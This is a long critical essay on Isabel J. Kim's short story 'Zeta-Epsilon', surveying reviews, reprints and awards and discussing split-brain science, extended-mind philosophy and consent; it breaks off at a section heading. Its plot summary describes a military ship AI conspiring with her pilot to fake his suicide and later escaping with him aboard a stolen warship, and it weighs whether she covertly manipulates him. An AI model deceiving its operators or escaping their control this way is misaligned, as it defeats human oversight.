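# "Zeta-Epsilon" by Isabel J. Kim: a pilot and a ship's AI joined from infancy

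## The story, its publication and its reception

"Zeta-Epsilon" is a science fiction short story by the American writer Isabel J. Kim. Its main characters are Zed, a human pilot, and Epsilon, an artificial intelligence who has talked to him through a device in his brain since he was a baby. They grow up as something like brother and sister, serve together on a military starship, and eventually run off with the ship. *Clarkesworld*, an online magazine of science fiction and fantasy, published the story in issue 198 (March 2023).

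Kim is a Korean-American writer who lives in New York City, according to Pan Macmillan's author page, *Isabel J. Kim*. She also practises law and podcasts, and the science fiction magazine Reactor's author page, *Isabel J. Kim*, lists *Sublimation* as her first novel. Her most decorated short story, "Why Don't We Just Kill the Kid in the Omelas Hole", came after "Zeta-Epsilon" and won Nebula, Locus and British SF Association awards in 2025, according to Science Fiction Awards Database's *Isabel J Kim Titles*.

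Kim's story was one of eight new works of fiction in issue 198 of *Clarkesworld*, and others also featured captive machines. Victoria Silverwolf reviewed all eight for the short fiction site Tangent Online in *Clarkesworld #198, March 2023*. She reports that in Fiona Moore's "The Spoil Heap" a programmer removes the restrictions on a rich man's robots, and that in Louise Hughes's "AI Aboard the Golden Parrot" a crew of AIs sails to a human city to free others. *Clarkesworld* also released "Zeta-Epsilon" as a recording, *Zeta-Epsilon by Isabel J. Kim (audio)* (2023), read by Kate Baker.

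### What happens, in order

James Wallace Harris gives the fullest retelling in his November 2024 review on the blog Classics of Science Fiction. It begins when Zed's parents agree to have a tiny device put into his brain that lets him talk silently with Epsilon, whom Harris describes as a large black sphere. Harris says Zed is a small boy at this point, but Silverwolf says he is an infant, as does Karen Burnham in *Karen Burnham Reviews Short Fiction*, her column for the trade magazine *Locus*. Burnham adds that Zed grows up "more or less as an experimental subject", and Harris says the parents were using him for AI research.

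They tell Zed that the voice in his head is his sister, and he goes on thinking of Epsilon that way. According to Harris, she slips him answers at school, covers for his clumsiness with other people, and remembers things for him, so his own long-term memory never fully develops. Zed also has aphantasia, the inability to form mental images. Harris, who has the same condition, could not tell whether Kim meant that Zed was born with it or that Epsilon had taken over this function too.

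As an adult, Zed commands and pilots a military starship, and Epsilon navigates. The ship is at war, and Harris writes that the pair were always destined for it. Burnham calls the career completely successful, while Silverwolf calls them unhappy with their assignment, so presumably they did the job well but wanted to leave it. Harris quotes a speech from these years in which Epsilon tells a second shift officer, Jya San Yore, that she does not think in language and has to borrow "Zed's brain and tongue" to speak. She compares talking to the officer to composing a sonnet in an archaic language for an ant.

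Midway through this career, Zed steps out of an airlock without a spacesuit. He and Epsilon have planned it to look like suicide. Epsilon wants him to be free and tells him not to come back. He survives, injured, and reaches neutral territory, where a doctor asks what it is like to talk to Epsilon. Zed answers with a list of theories about what she might be, none of which matches how talking to her felt to him.

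Zed does poorly on his own. The device works by radio and Epsilon is out of range, so while he recovers he can think only of getting back within range of her. Eventually he goes back and steals Epsilon and the spaceship, and they leave together.

The story continues long after that escape. Silverwolf mentions the AI's "inevitable destruction in the far future", which Harris leaves out. In *The Best American Science Fiction and Fantasy 2024*, a review of an anthology that reprinted the story, Gary K. Wolfe thought that Kim's real interest was in this part of the story and how short human lives are compared with those of the machines. So Epsilon apparently outlives Zed by a long time.

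Reviewers differ about what Epsilon physically is. Silverwolf and Harris describe her as the navigator, while Burnham calls her a "ship-controlling AI". Siobhan Maria Carroll (2025), in *Science Fiction, Fantasy, and the End of Earnestness* for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, calls her a "sentient spacecraft". The publicity text on John Joseph Adams' *Best American Science Fiction and Fantasy 2024* page refers to "sentient spaceships", in the plural, that grow up with their human pilots. Harris's description is probably the safest to rely on. He gives Epsilon a body of her own, the black sphere, and says that Zed steals both Epsilon and the ship she travels in. A navigator with access to every system could easily strike one reader as the ship's controller and another as the ship itself. The plural in the publicity text is harder to explain. Wolfe also writes of humans and the machines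 "with which they are paired", which suggests that this military has other pilots like Zed, but no reviewer describes a second pair.

### The order in which Kim tells it

Kim opens the story with the airlock. Burnham describes it as then alternating between flashbacks and a present-day narrative, slowly revealing the reason for what Zed did. Silverwolf found it more restless, writing that it "constantly hops back and forth in time", from Zed's infancy to Epsilon's end.

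The opening conceals both that Zed is alive and that Epsilon was in on the deception. The second secret probably shapes the reading more. Readers who believe Zed killed himself will search the childhood scenes for what went wrong, and will find an operation he never asked for, a memory that never grew properly, and a career other people chose for him. To a reader who knows the truth, the same scenes are the history of two people so close that one would send the other away for his own good.

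The story seemed plotless to Harris on his first reading. He read it again after buying an anthology that reprinted it, and this time he saw a mystery, with flashbacks that show what it is like to be a cyborg and explain the suicide. On a third reading he noticed that Epsilon tells Zed not to return, which changed his interpretation again.

Silverwolf was less sure that the trick was fair. She wrote that Kim "misleads the reader" at the start, and that this "might be seen as clever plotting or as something of a cheat", but did not choose between the two. The answer depends on what the narrator asserts. It would be a lie to state that Zed died, since he did not, but detective novelists often do the equivalent of describing a man going out of an airlock without a suit and letting readers assume that he died. Silverwolf's own description suggests that Kim did the latter, since it has her mentioning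 an event and holding back "the true facts" until much later. Burnham, who took care not to spoil the surprise, wrote only that Zed "appears to throw himself out". If the narration is as careful as Burnham's wording, it is hard to call it a cheat.

It was also the only fault Silverwolf found with the story. She complained of implausible premises in two other stories from the issue and unlikely coincidences in a third, but made no such complaint about this story's premise of a baby with an AI in his head.

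### Judgements on the craft

Burnham liked the story, calling it "a strange plot and a lovely story". She paired it with Jonathan Kincade's "Love is a Process of Unbecoming", from the same issue, as two strange cases of symbiosis. Kincade's narrator is a microbe that despises the man it has infected, so Kim's pair are the happy version by comparison. Burnham discussed six stories that month, and the recommended list at the end of the column includes all but these two. She gave no reason. The omission should not count for much against "Zeta-Epsilon", because being reviewed at all was a distinction. In a typical month she read 40 to 50 stories and reviewed 20 to 25 of them.

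Harris criticized the story the most, mainly for being "mostly told". He says it has very little drama and that its two main conversations exist to convey information. In his best example, Kim simply reports that a man who is supposed to be dead makes his way back to a warship and steals it, along with the AI on board. Harris wanted to see this "acted out scene by scene". He thought the story might have disappointed him because it was too short, and that it could serve as the outline of a novel.

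Carroll, however, called it "a deft example of a tightly structured narrative". She teaches English at the University of Delaware and was considering which stories she might assign. Her favourites were those likely to start an argument in class, but she put "Zeta-Epsilon" in a second group, of stories that illustrate a particular point of craft.

These two verdicts can both be right. Carroll admired the story's tight structure, which is a matter of which events Kim includes and where she puts them, while Harris objected to how much of the story is summarised rather than shown. A short story that runs from a baby's operation to the destruction of a machine in the far future has to summarise heavily, and the tightness Carroll admired may well depend on the summary Harris disliked. Carroll gave her view in a single sentence and did not argue for it. The best evidence for it comes from Harris,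 who at first thought the story had no plot but found one on going back to it.

They do disagree about the theft. If the story is chiefly a puzzle about why Zed went out of the airlock, the climax comes when the reader learns the truth, and a few lines are enough for the theft that follows. If it is chiefly about whether the two of them will get free, the theft is the climax, and Kim has skipped it. The opening sets up the puzzle, which supports Carroll. But after the puzzle is solved, Zed still has to discover that he cannot bear his freedom and act on that, and by then the reader has good reason to want to watch, so Harris's objection seems fair on this one episode.

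Harris's other objection is weaker. He doubted that anyone would remember the story, and compared it with three from the 1950s that people still read: Alfred Bester's "Fondly Fahrenheit", which is also about a human and a robot in symbiosis, Fritz Leiber's "Coming Attraction" and Ward Moore's "Lot". All three are dark and, he says, dazzlingly told. He wondered whether stories with happy endings lack the edge that makes a story last. "Zeta-Epsilon" would have a happy ending if it stopped at the escape, but Silverwolf and Wolfe both noticed that Kim continues to a time when the machine's life has dwarfed the man's. That is a fairly dark ending for a pair who could not stand to be out of radio range of each other.

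None of this stopped Harris from calling it a fun story, and he could see why an editor would want to reprint it.

### Reprints and awards

Two anthologies reprinted "Zeta-Epsilon" in 2024. Allan Kaster made it the opening story of *The Year's Top Robot and AI Stories: Fifth Annual Collection*, published by Infinivox. It also appeared in *The Best American Science Fiction and Fantasy 2024*, which Mariner published that October. John Joseph Adams' *2024 Table of Contents* lists it among the book's ten science fiction stories. "Zeta-Epsilon" and Thomas Ha's "Window Boy" are the only two of the ten from *Clarkesworld*.

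Wolfe explains the second book's unusual selection method in his review. Each year Adams, the series editor, lists 80 stories, half of them science fiction and half fantasy. He removes the authors' names and the places of publication and sends the stories to a guest editor, who picks ten of each kind. The guest editor for 2024 was Hugh Howey, who wrote the dystopian story "Wool". He chose "Zeta-Epsilon" as one of ten from a field of forty, without seeing its author's name. This is decent evidence that the story appeals on its own merits. However, only the second stage was blind, since Adams knew whose stories he was shortlisting, and the final choice reflects one person's taste. Carroll thought Howey's taste leaned somewhat towards crowd-pleasing stories.

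The story's record with voters is thinner, and some listings make it look better than it was. Members of the World Science Fiction Convention vote on the Hugo Awards each year, and the convention sends them a bundle of reading called the voter packet. Author Wars' *Zeta-Epsilon*, a database entry, includes the 2024 packet among the story's printings, and Harris wrongly concluded from this that the story was up for a Hugo. File 770's *Glasgow 2024 Hugo Voter Packet Available* (2024) itemises the contents, and the story is not among the six short story finalists. Neil Clarke, the editor of *Clarkesworld*, was a finalist for Best Editor, Short Form, which he won, and his part of the packet held "multiple edited stories". "Zeta-Epsilon" was very likely included as a sample of his work.

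"Zeta-Epsilon" did not come close to the Hugo ballot. Glasgow 2024's *2024 Hugo Voting Statistics* (2024) lists the sixteen short stories that lasted longest in the nomination count, out of 612 nominated, and "Zeta-Epsilon" is not among them. The list does include Moore's "The Spoil Heap", from the same issue of the magazine, and another story by Kim, "Day Ten Thousand", which received 26 nominations and missed the final ballot by two votes.

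Author Wars also credits "Zeta-Epsilon" with a nomination in the *Locus* poll, an annual vote open to the public. The story is not among the ten short story finalists announced by Locus (2024) or in the ranked list in Science Fiction Awards Database's *Locus Awards 2024*. The most likely explanation is that Author Wars counts any story printed on the ballot as a nominee. *Locus* publishes a long list of recommended reading each year, and in an announcement about eleven of its own stories, Uncanny Magazine treats inclusion on that list and in the poll as going together.

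*Clarkesworld*'s readers also preferred Kim's other 2023 story, "Day Ten Thousand", to "Zeta-Epsilon". Locus' *2023 Clarkesworld Readers' Poll Winners* (2024) lists "Day Ten Thousand" second, behind Naomi Kritzer's "Better Living Through Algorithms", while "Zeta-Epsilon" did not make the top three. "Day Ten Thousand" appeared in the June issue, three months after "Zeta-Epsilon", and may have drawn votes from the earlier story. Howey, however, picked "Zeta-Epsilon" from a list without names.

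## Whether Zed and Epsilon are one mind or two

Silverwolf thought much of "Zeta-Epsilon" was about what Zed and Epsilon are to each other. She wrote that they are sometimes two aspects of the same person and sometimes friends or siblings. The main reason to consider them one person is how much of Zed's thinking Epsilon does.

### What each does for the other

Epsilon remembers things for Zed, gives him answers and smooths over his dealings with other people. Harris suggests reading the story as a metaphor for the smartphone, with Epsilon as a version of Siri or Alexa inside the head, and admits that he would probably take the easy way out too. But a phone mostly remembers things for its owner, while Epsilon also judges what a classmate or an officer feels and what Zed should say next, which is close to what most of us mean by a personality.

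Epsilon does not think in words, so to say anything to a human she needs Zed's mouth and the parts of his brain that make sentences. The voice Zed has heard since infancy is therefore probably partly his own work, because his brain puts what Epsilon sends into words. If so, there is no clear boundary between them, but they could still be two minds. A diplomat who speaks through an interpreter still has her own opinions, even though the interpreter supplies every word the other side hears.

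Zed and Epsilon's dependence on each other is also weak evidence that they are one mind. The psychologist Daniel Wegner used the term "transactive memory" for the way couples divide up remembering, so that one knows the birthdays and the other knows where the passports are. Each is worse off without the other, but they are still two people. Whether Zed and Epsilon have separate points of view matters more.

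### The theories Zed gives the doctor

Zed offers the doctor six explanations of what Epsilon might be, all of which the pair have already considered.

Epsilon might be an alter, one of the separate identities of a person with dissociative identity disorder. An officer who watched Epsilon speak through Zed's mouth would see something much like a switch between identities. But people with the disorder often can't remember in one identity what happened in another, while Zed seems to have no blank periods when Epsilon takes over. He also talks with her while fully present himself.

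Epsilon is probably not a tulpa, a companion that someone creates on purpose by imagining it and talking to it for months, until it seems to answer by itself. Zed was a baby when the voice began, so he could not have set out to create one. People who make tulpas also usually picture them, and Zed cannot form mental images.

Epsilon seems to be more than an imaginary friend, because it gave Zed answers at school that he apparently did not have, and an imaginary friend knows only what the child knows. Zed's age does make an imaginary friend more likely, since small children often invent companions and some complain that the companions disobey them.

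Zed's fourth theory is that Epsilon is a hallucination that his brain walled off to make sense of having a processor attached to it. The machine would then be real, but the person in it would not.

The fifth is priming, the effect of earlier experience on how someone interprets later experience. The adults around Zed kept calling Epsilon his sister, and perhaps he heard a sister because they had told him to expect one. This fits his childhood well, but it explains why he thinks of her as a sister better than why he thinks anyone is there. One could test it with a second child who had the same device but whose parents called it a tool.

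Last, Epsilon might be what it feels like when a brain absorbs a system that nobody designed to communicate with it. This is the hardest of the six possibilities to rule out, because the black sphere could exist, calculate well and navigate a warship without having a mind of its own. Good answers at school are therefore no evidence against it. A wish that came from the sphere and not from Zed would be evidence, and the best candidate is Epsilon's instruction not to come back, which was the opposite of what Zed turned out to want. Even that isn't conclusive, because plenty of people have an inner voice that tells them to do what they would rather not.

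Epsilon's silence after the airlock seems to be better evidence that she is a separate mind, though it isn't conclusive. An alter or an imaginary friend would exist in Zed's head, so it should have gone with him. But Zed knew that the device worked by radio, and a voice his brain had invented might have fallen silent because he expected it to. To settle the question, somebody would have to switch off the link without telling him.

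Zed grants that many of these theories could be true, then says, "But it's not how it felt." His testimony is evidence, because he is the only witness and some of the theories predict a particular feeling. An imaginary friend, for instance, ought to feel at least slightly made up. But his testimony doesn't count against the last theory, that his brain turned a machine's signals into a sister, because that would feel exactly like having a sister.

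People can also be confidently wrong about what is going on in their own heads. The paper *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* retells the famous case of a patient whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of his brain. Experimenters showed a chicken claw to his left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, and a snow scene to his right. When they asked him to point to matching cards, he chose a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. The shovel matched the snow scene, but the hemisphere that controlled his speech had not seen it. Asked to explain the shovel, he said, "Oh, that's simple", and that you need one to clean out the chicken shed.

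Zed is in a better position than this patient, who made up his reason on the spot. Zed has thought about the alternatives for years, although he did the thinking with Epsilon.

### Split brains

Zed mentions the same operation, a callosotomy, to the doctor as a possible metaphor, and says Epsilon likes it. Surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of about 250 million nerve fibres that joins the brain's hemispheres, so that epileptic seizures cannot spread across it. Zed calls the operation archaic. Fernandez (2025) reports in *New findings in split-brain science* that it is already rare, though surgeons in a few places still use it as a last resort.

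Each hemisphere controls the opposite side of the body, and speech usually depends on the left one. Michael Miller, a psychologist who studies these patients, gave Fernandez an example. A patient holding a comb in the left hand with their eyes closed cannot say what it is, but combs their hair when told to use it.

A test from the 1970s comes closest to Epsilon's situation, because it let a mute half-brain answer questions. The patient was a boy known as P.S., and LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977), in *A Divided Mind*, describe the procedure:

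1. P.S. sat about a metre from a screen and stared at a dot in the middle.
2. The examiner asked a question with the key words missing, such as "Who blank?"
3. The missing words ("are you?") flashed up to the left of the dot for 100 to 150 milliseconds, so that only his right hemisphere received them.
4. P.S. could not say what the words were. He then spelled out an answer in Scrabble letters, mostly with his left hand.

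He spelled "Paul" for his name, "Liz" for his favourite girl, and "Sunday" for the next day. When asked what job he would pick, he spelled "automobile race". When the examiners asked him aloud what he wanted to do for a living, he said he would be a draftsman.

LeDoux and colleagues were answering a challenge from Donald MacKay, who had argued that a split brain is not a split mind until each half has its own way of valuing events and setting goals. This is also a good test for Zed and Epsilon. By Harris's account, they disagree about the most important decision in the story, whether Zed should stay away. Epsilon puts his freedom first, while he puts being with her first, so by MacKay's test they are two minds.

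In the same paper, LeDoux and colleagues noted that P.S. had unusually good language in his right hemisphere, and that they saw no comparable evidence of consciousness in patients without it. They wondered whether language might be necessary for the richer parts of mental life. If it is, Epsilon, who does not think in words, would need Zed to have much of a self. But the researchers allowed that the connection might be spurious. A simpler explanation is that a hemisphere unable to spell could not tell an examiner what job it wanted, even if it were conscious.

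The philosopher Thomas Nagel (1971), in *Brain bisection and the unity of consciousness*, concluded that no whole number is the correct count of minds in split-brain patients, because he found a problem with each possible answer. If there is one mind, in the left hemisphere, then the right hemisphere's intelligent answers come from nobody. If one mind spans both hemispheres, it fails to combine two things it perceives at the same moment. Two minds would fit the experiments, but outside the laboratory the patients behave like anyone else. Nagel also found it implausible that a second mind exists only during experiments. Derek Parfit came to a similar view, according to *Split Brains*, a paper comparing the two philosophers. Elizabeth Schechter disagrees with both, arguing that each patient has two minds and is nonetheless one of us, according to Washington University in St. Louis' page on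 her book *Self-Consciousness and ‘Split’ Brains*.

Nagel's puzzle applies to Zed and Epsilon to some extent, because on duty they presumably work like a single pilot. But the patients he discussed had one body each and had started life with one undivided brain. Epsilon has her own sphere, which stays aboard the warship while Zed lies in a hospital bed. That makes it much easier to argue that Zed and Epsilon are two minds than it was to argue that P.S. had two.

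Researchers still disagree about whether real split-brain patients have one mind or two. At the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's March 2026 session, *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes*, Edward de Haan described two patients who could not compare shapes across the two sides of their vision, yet could report what was on either side with either hand or in speech. He concluded that the operation splits perception without necessarily creating two conscious agents. Miller presented newer German patients as evidence for a divided mind. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) reports their results. One woman, TJ, could point to the spot where an examiner had touched her hand in all 26 trials, but could show the same spot on her other hand in only 4 of 30. Bekir and colleagues suspect that patients who seem more unified are cross-cuing,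 meaning that one half of the brain picks up hints from what the other half makes the body do. The groups of patients are tiny.

BT is the most useful of the German patients for thinking about Zed. His surgeon had to stop early and left about a centimetre of the bundle intact. Six years later BT passed every test as if nobody had operated on him. Bekir and colleagues think his brain had probably reorganised itself around the remaining strip. So a narrow connection can be enough to unify two halves of a brain, and the tiny size of the device between Zed and Epsilon doesn't rule out their being one mind. Zed's brain also had his whole childhood to adapt to the device. But BT's hemispheres had worked as one brain for 22 years before the operation, whereas Zed and Epsilon started out separate. BT's case doesn't show that a thin link can join two separate minds into one.

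Christof Koch took the argument further at the 2026 session. He favours integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a system affect one another. The theory predicts that as a surgeon cuts through the bundle, there will be a definite point at which cutting a few more fibres turns one mind into two. On this theory, if Zed and Epsilon were one mind, that mind would presumably also split suddenly as Zed drifted out of radio range.

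### The bicameral mind

Zed also asks the doctor about "bicameral mentalities". The phrase comes from the psychologist Julian Jaynes, who argued in *The Origin of Consciousness in the Breakdown of the Bicameral Mind* (1976) that people had no inner life of the modern kind until roughly 3,000 years ago. He thought that when they faced a hard decision, the right hemisphere produced a voice, which the left hemisphere heard as a god's command and obeyed. Jaynes relied heavily on the *Iliad*, whose heroes rarely deliberate and often act because a god has told them to. He argued that modern consciousness developed when large, disrupted societies became too complicated for people to manage by obeying the voices.

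Few historians or neuroscientists accept this. A poem is weak evidence about how its audience's brains worked. The philosopher Ned Block also objected that Jaynes had confused consciousness with the concept of consciousness. People may have had inner lives long before they had words for them. Daniel Dennett was more sympathetic. He liked the idea that culture helped build the modern mind, but he didn't endorse every detail.

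Zed calls the theory "bunk for biologics" but adds that Epsilon likes to put it in front of him. She has reason to, since he does hear a voice that knows more than he does and comes from somewhere else. But he lacks the obedience the theory describes, at least on the occasion that matters most, when Epsilon tells him to stay away and he returns.

### Can a sister be a notebook?

Both of Zed's comparisons are about dividing a brain. "The Extended Mind" (1998), by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, is about whether a mind can include things outside the skull. Their example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down whatever he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address there, just as someone else would recall it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was at that address before he looked, and that the notebook is part of his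 mind. They give four conditions for this, all of which bear on Zed.

- **The notebook is a constant in Otto's life.** So is Epsilon in Zed's, until the airlock.
- **Otto can get at the information easily.** Zed does better here, since he only has to think.
- **He trusts what he finds without checking it.** Zed seems to. Someone who had always double-checked Epsilon would have developed a memory to check her against.
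- **The information is there because he once accepted it.** This holds for Zed's own past, which he lived through before she stored it. It fails for the school answers, which he had never learned.

Clark and Chalmers were unsure about the fourth condition, but it gives a sensible result in Zed's case. What Epsilon remembers for him can count as his memory, while what she simply knows and tells him is hers.

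Epsilon wants things, unlike Otto's notebook, but Clark and Chalmers saw no reason in principle why that should matter. They thought one partner in an unusually interdependent couple could play the notebook's role for the other. I think they are right, but some of Zed's memories can be in Epsilon without the whole of Epsilon being in Zed. If a wife keeps her husband's appointments in her head, his belief that he sees the dentist on Tuesday may be partly located in her, but that doesn't make her wish to leave him his wish too. Epsilon, unlike the notebook, could also decide not to tell Zed something, so he has more reason to check than he seems to feel.

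### Out of range

The story comes closest to testing whether Zed and Epsilon are one mind or two during Zed's time in neutral territory. He does badly there, and Harris says he feels incomplete. Both readings predict this, since half a mind would feel incomplete, and so would a man whose sister had been in his head all his life.

The way Zed misses Epsilon is more informative, because he knows exactly whom he has lost. The half of TJ's brain that talked did not know that it had lost touch with the other half. When she held an object in her left hand, she insisted that she felt nothing there, and when she failed at a block puzzle with her right hand, she decided that something was wrong with her eyesight. In his answer to the doctor, Zed keeps track of whose ideas were whose, crediting Epsilon with the surgical metaphor and saying "we" only for what they worked out together. He also holds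 a sophisticated conversation about consciousness without her, and later gets back to a warship on his own.

Zed may still have lost more than company. If Clark and Chalmers are right, his memories stayed on the ship, and he went out of the airlock without part of his own mind. I find it most convincing that Zed and Epsilon are two minds, and that part of Zed's is kept in Epsilon.

Epsilon's long survival after Zed's death also fits the two-mind reading. A defender of the one-mind reading could reply that a mind can outlive one of its parts, since patients have lived for decades after surgeons removed a whole hemisphere of their brains. Epsilon presumably still has Zed's memories, so someone who ties identity to memory, as John Locke did, might say that a little of him lasts as long as she does. But the contrast in lifespans that Wolfe picked out only makes sense if Zed's life and Epsilon's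 are separate. She also probably lost the language she borrowed from him, unless someone else lent her theirs.

### Kim's other divided selves

Kim has written about doubled people since the start of her career. In "Homecoming Is Just Another Word for the Sublimation of the Self" (2021), emigrants often split in two at the border, and one copy stays behind. Soyoung Kang, who lives in America, hears from her Korean copy when their grandfather dies. Burnham wrote that the tension comes from learning that the copies can recombine. In *“Sublimation” explores the seductive allure of “what might have been”*, an Audible interview with Sam Danis, Kim said she drew on her own childhood in both countries. She also said she expanded the story into the novel *Sublimation* partly to explore how technology mediates "our relationship with our selves". "You, Me, Her, You, Her, I" is closer to "Zeta-Epsilon",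 since its AI inhabits an art student's body and discovers what it is like to make art. In *Read a short story by Isabel J. Kim*, Kim explains that she wrote it a year after giving up on art school for law. She describes both that story and *Sublimation* as being about the chance to experience someone else's existence from the inside. Soyoung and the AI come to that experience late, whereas Zed has had Epsilon in his head for as long as he can remember.

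## Consent, and whether a mind can be equipment

If Zed and Epsilon are two people, other people used both of them. Eamonn Murphy (2025), reviewing Howey's anthology for the website SFcrowsnest, writes that the military pays for their relationship from the start, owns it and runs it by its own rules. The surgery on Zed, the creation of Epsilon, their years of service and Zed's return to the ship each raise a different problem about consent. Only the return was a choice Zed could make unsupervised.

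### The parents' decision

A baby can't consent, so someone else has to decide for it, which is known as proxy consent. In ordinary medicine, parents should choose whatever is best for the child. *More than one and less than many*, a paper on first trials of cell and gene therapies in children, cites some work that applies this standard to research too and some that rejects it there. Research is a harder case because a study is done to learn something, and the child who takes the risk may not benefit.

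American rules deal with this by limiting what parents can agree to. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Additional Protections for Children Involved as Subjects in Research* (2017) covers studies that the US health department runs or funds. It requires both a parent's permission and the approval of a review board, which can approve a study on only three grounds. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia notes that the Food and Drug Administration, which would probably have to approve a trial of a brain implant, has nearly identical rules.

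The simplest ground for approval is that the study carries minimal risk, roughly that of daily life or a routine check-up. Putting a device into a healthy baby's brain is far riskier. A board can accept more risk if the child stands to benefit directly and no alternative offers a better balance of risk and benefit. Zed did get a companion and the right answers at school, but children can make friends and learn their schoolwork without surgery. The remaining ground allows slightly more than minimal risk to learn something vital about a disorder the child has, and Zed apparently had none.

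If a study fails on all three, the health secretary can still allow it after consulting experts and the public, but only if it might help with a serious problem affecting children's health or welfare. A shortage of good warship pilots is not such a problem, so by this standard the parents should not have agreed.

The same rules require researchers to seek the child's own agreement, called assent, once the child is capable of giving it, and failing to object doesn't count. Zed's parents had years to ask him, but even a sincere yes would have been hard to interpret, because they were running the experiment and his sister would have heard the question. *Children's participation in assent to paediatric oncology research*, a study of families affected by cancer, found that children's relationships with their parents strongly shaped how they took part.

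This double role is probably the worst thing about the arrangement. *Developing a new justification for assent* argues that a researcher has separate duties to the parents and to the child, which is easiest to see when parents and child disagree. In *Ethical concerns when recruiting children with cancer for research*, Swedish hospital staff described parents who wanted to enrol a dying child to help future patients. The staff thought it better to leave out a child who was unwilling. No separate researcher could take Zed's side in this way, because his parents were the researchers. For children in state care, the American rules require an independent advocate in some of the riskier studies. Zed badly needed one, but he wouldn't have qualified because he had parents.

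The best defence of the parents is that the link may only work if a brain grows up with it. Surgeons give deaf babies cochlear implants for a similar reason, since the brain learns to make sense of speech most easily in the first few years. Waiting for the child's consent would mean losing much of the benefit. Some Deaf people object to those implants, but an implant doesn't commit a child to a career. Zed and Epsilon were always destined for a warship, which conflicts with what the philosopher Joel Feinberg called a child's "right to an open future", meaning that parents shouldn't close off choices that belong to the adult their child will become.

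Zed may also have been the first of many. In a 2024 Goodreads review of the anthology, Austin Beeman calls him a "Gen-1 Pilot", which suggests that the military planned later generations. If so, each of Zed's successes made it more likely that someone would operate on another baby.

### What Epsilon and the adult Zed could refuse

Like any child, Epsilon was created without her consent. But her makers had a job for her before she existed, and no reviewer mentions anyone asking her later whether she wanted it. Asking would have been awkward because she can speak only through Zed, a boy who had never agreed to interpret for her.

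Those responsible for Epsilon may have thought there was no one to ask for consent. Alex Brown (2023), in *Must Read Short Speculative Fiction*, writes that Epsilon is "supposed to be just a bunch of code", though to Zed she is much more. If she is only code, the question of her consent doesn't arise. But she told an officer that talking to the officer was like talking to an ant, and after that someone could have asked whether she had views on her posting.

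Zed may well have accepted his commission as an adult. Brown gives his rank as Pilot-Commander, and no reviewer describes anyone forcing him to join. But even without threats, his acceptance would mean little as consent, because the military owned Epsilon. Turning the job down presumably meant losing her, along with whatever she remembered for him.

### Who decided that Zed should return

Harris asks whether Zed is "just a puppet for Epsilon". He offers a sentimental reading of the ending, in which the two simply want to be together and live free, and a cynical one, in which Epsilon is in full control. He thinks there are enough clues to support the cynical reading. He doesn't list them, but Epsilon's habits of thinking for Zed and speaking with his mouth are the obvious candidates.

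Those habits show only that she could have steered him. Her instruction not to come back, which Harris noticed on his third reading, suggests that she didn't. Harris takes it to mean that she wanted Zed to be independent. Zed also longed to return while he was out of radio range, when Epsilon could no longer put anything into his head, which counts against the cynical reading. And if she had only wanted to escape with him, she had no obvious need to send him into a vacuum first. Zed commanded the ship and she navigated it, so they could have tried to take it while they were both aboard.

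A cynical reader could argue that Epsilon knew he would return, and told him not to so that he would think returning was his own idea. She had known him since he was a baby and could probably predict him very well. But she would have had to count on him surviving the airlock and on nobody in neutral territory persuading him to stay. This theory is also suspiciously hard to refute, because asking him to come back would have looked like control too.

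The sentimental reading is more accurate, but it makes Zed and Epsilon sound more united than they were. Epsilon wanted Zed to stay away, and he overruled her.

### Whether the wish was his own

Epsilon may have shaped Zed's wishes without giving him any orders. Philosophers call a wish shaped by limited or imposed circumstances an adaptive preference. Jon Elster's standard example, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), is the fox in the fable who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum worried that when very deprived people say they are satisfied, a government could use their answers as an excuse to do nothing. Zed's parents arranged for him to have one constant companion, and he grew up wanting that companion more than anything else.

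Kim writes in her opening sentence, which Brown quotes, that Zed "halves his own mind and walks away". If this is literally true, wanting Epsilon back is no more suspicious than wanting back a lost memory. If Zed and Epsilon are two people, the wish needs more explanation.

Zed was free in neutral territory and still wanted to go back, so he wasn't just dismissing a freedom he couldn't have. But this wasn't a fair trial of freedom, because he was injured and had grown up relying on Epsilon to remember things and to handle other people. He may have wanted to go back because he didn't know how to live alone. He would have needed years, and a good deal of help, to find out whether he could like it.

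Still, nobody chooses their earliest attachments. If a wish were ours only when we had chosen the circumstances that produced it, hardly anyone's love for a sibling would be their own. John Christman proposed a more forgiving test. Roughly, a wish is a person's own if they would not have resisted the way it developed had they understood what was happening. Zed's answer to the doctor shows that he understands a good deal, and he still wants her back. That is decent evidence that the wish is his, although the mind he used to examine it also developed with the link in place.

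Zed's consent to his career is more doubtful. Silverwolf writes that the pair disliked their assignment enough to work out a way to change their destinies. By the end, Zed has kept the sister his parents gave him but rejected their purpose in giving her to him.

### Why Zed's happiness doesn't settle it

Harris objects that "we never feel Zeta is oppressed", because Zed loves Epsilon. He says that Kim tells readers about the pair's anguish, but their relationship interested him so much more that it "upstages the enslavement plot completely". He accepts that the military enslaved them, but complains that the writing didn't make him feel it.

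Beeman seems to have felt it more. He says Zed struggles with the confines of the bond and begins to question his role. Carroll thought the stories in the anthology as a whole focused more on people implicated in unjust systems than on rebels or victims, which may explain the difference. Zed commands a warship, does it well and loves his navigator, so a reader looking for a victim could easily fail to see him as one. The objection is reasonable as criticism, especially if the anguish gets less space than the companionship.

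Someone may have wronged Zed even if he is content, and Harris doesn't claim otherwise. Consent has to be given beforehand by someone able to refuse, and a person can come to feel content without ever having given it. Suppose a surgeon repairing a patient's knee also straightens the patient's nose without asking. The patient may love the new nose, but the surgeon still had no right to change it.

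Zed's contentment is weaker evidence than the patient's. The patient lived with the old nose for decades and can compare it with the new one, whereas Zed has no memory of life before the implant. His parents' decision also helped shape the man whose opinion we would be asking.

Zed's happiness matters in judging how badly they treated him. He would have a much stronger complaint if he were miserable, and parents often count on their children thanking them later for things like vaccinations or violin lessons. But Zed could be grateful for Epsilon and still object to the operation, just as someone can be glad to exist and still think their parents had them for bad reasons.

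### Theft or departure

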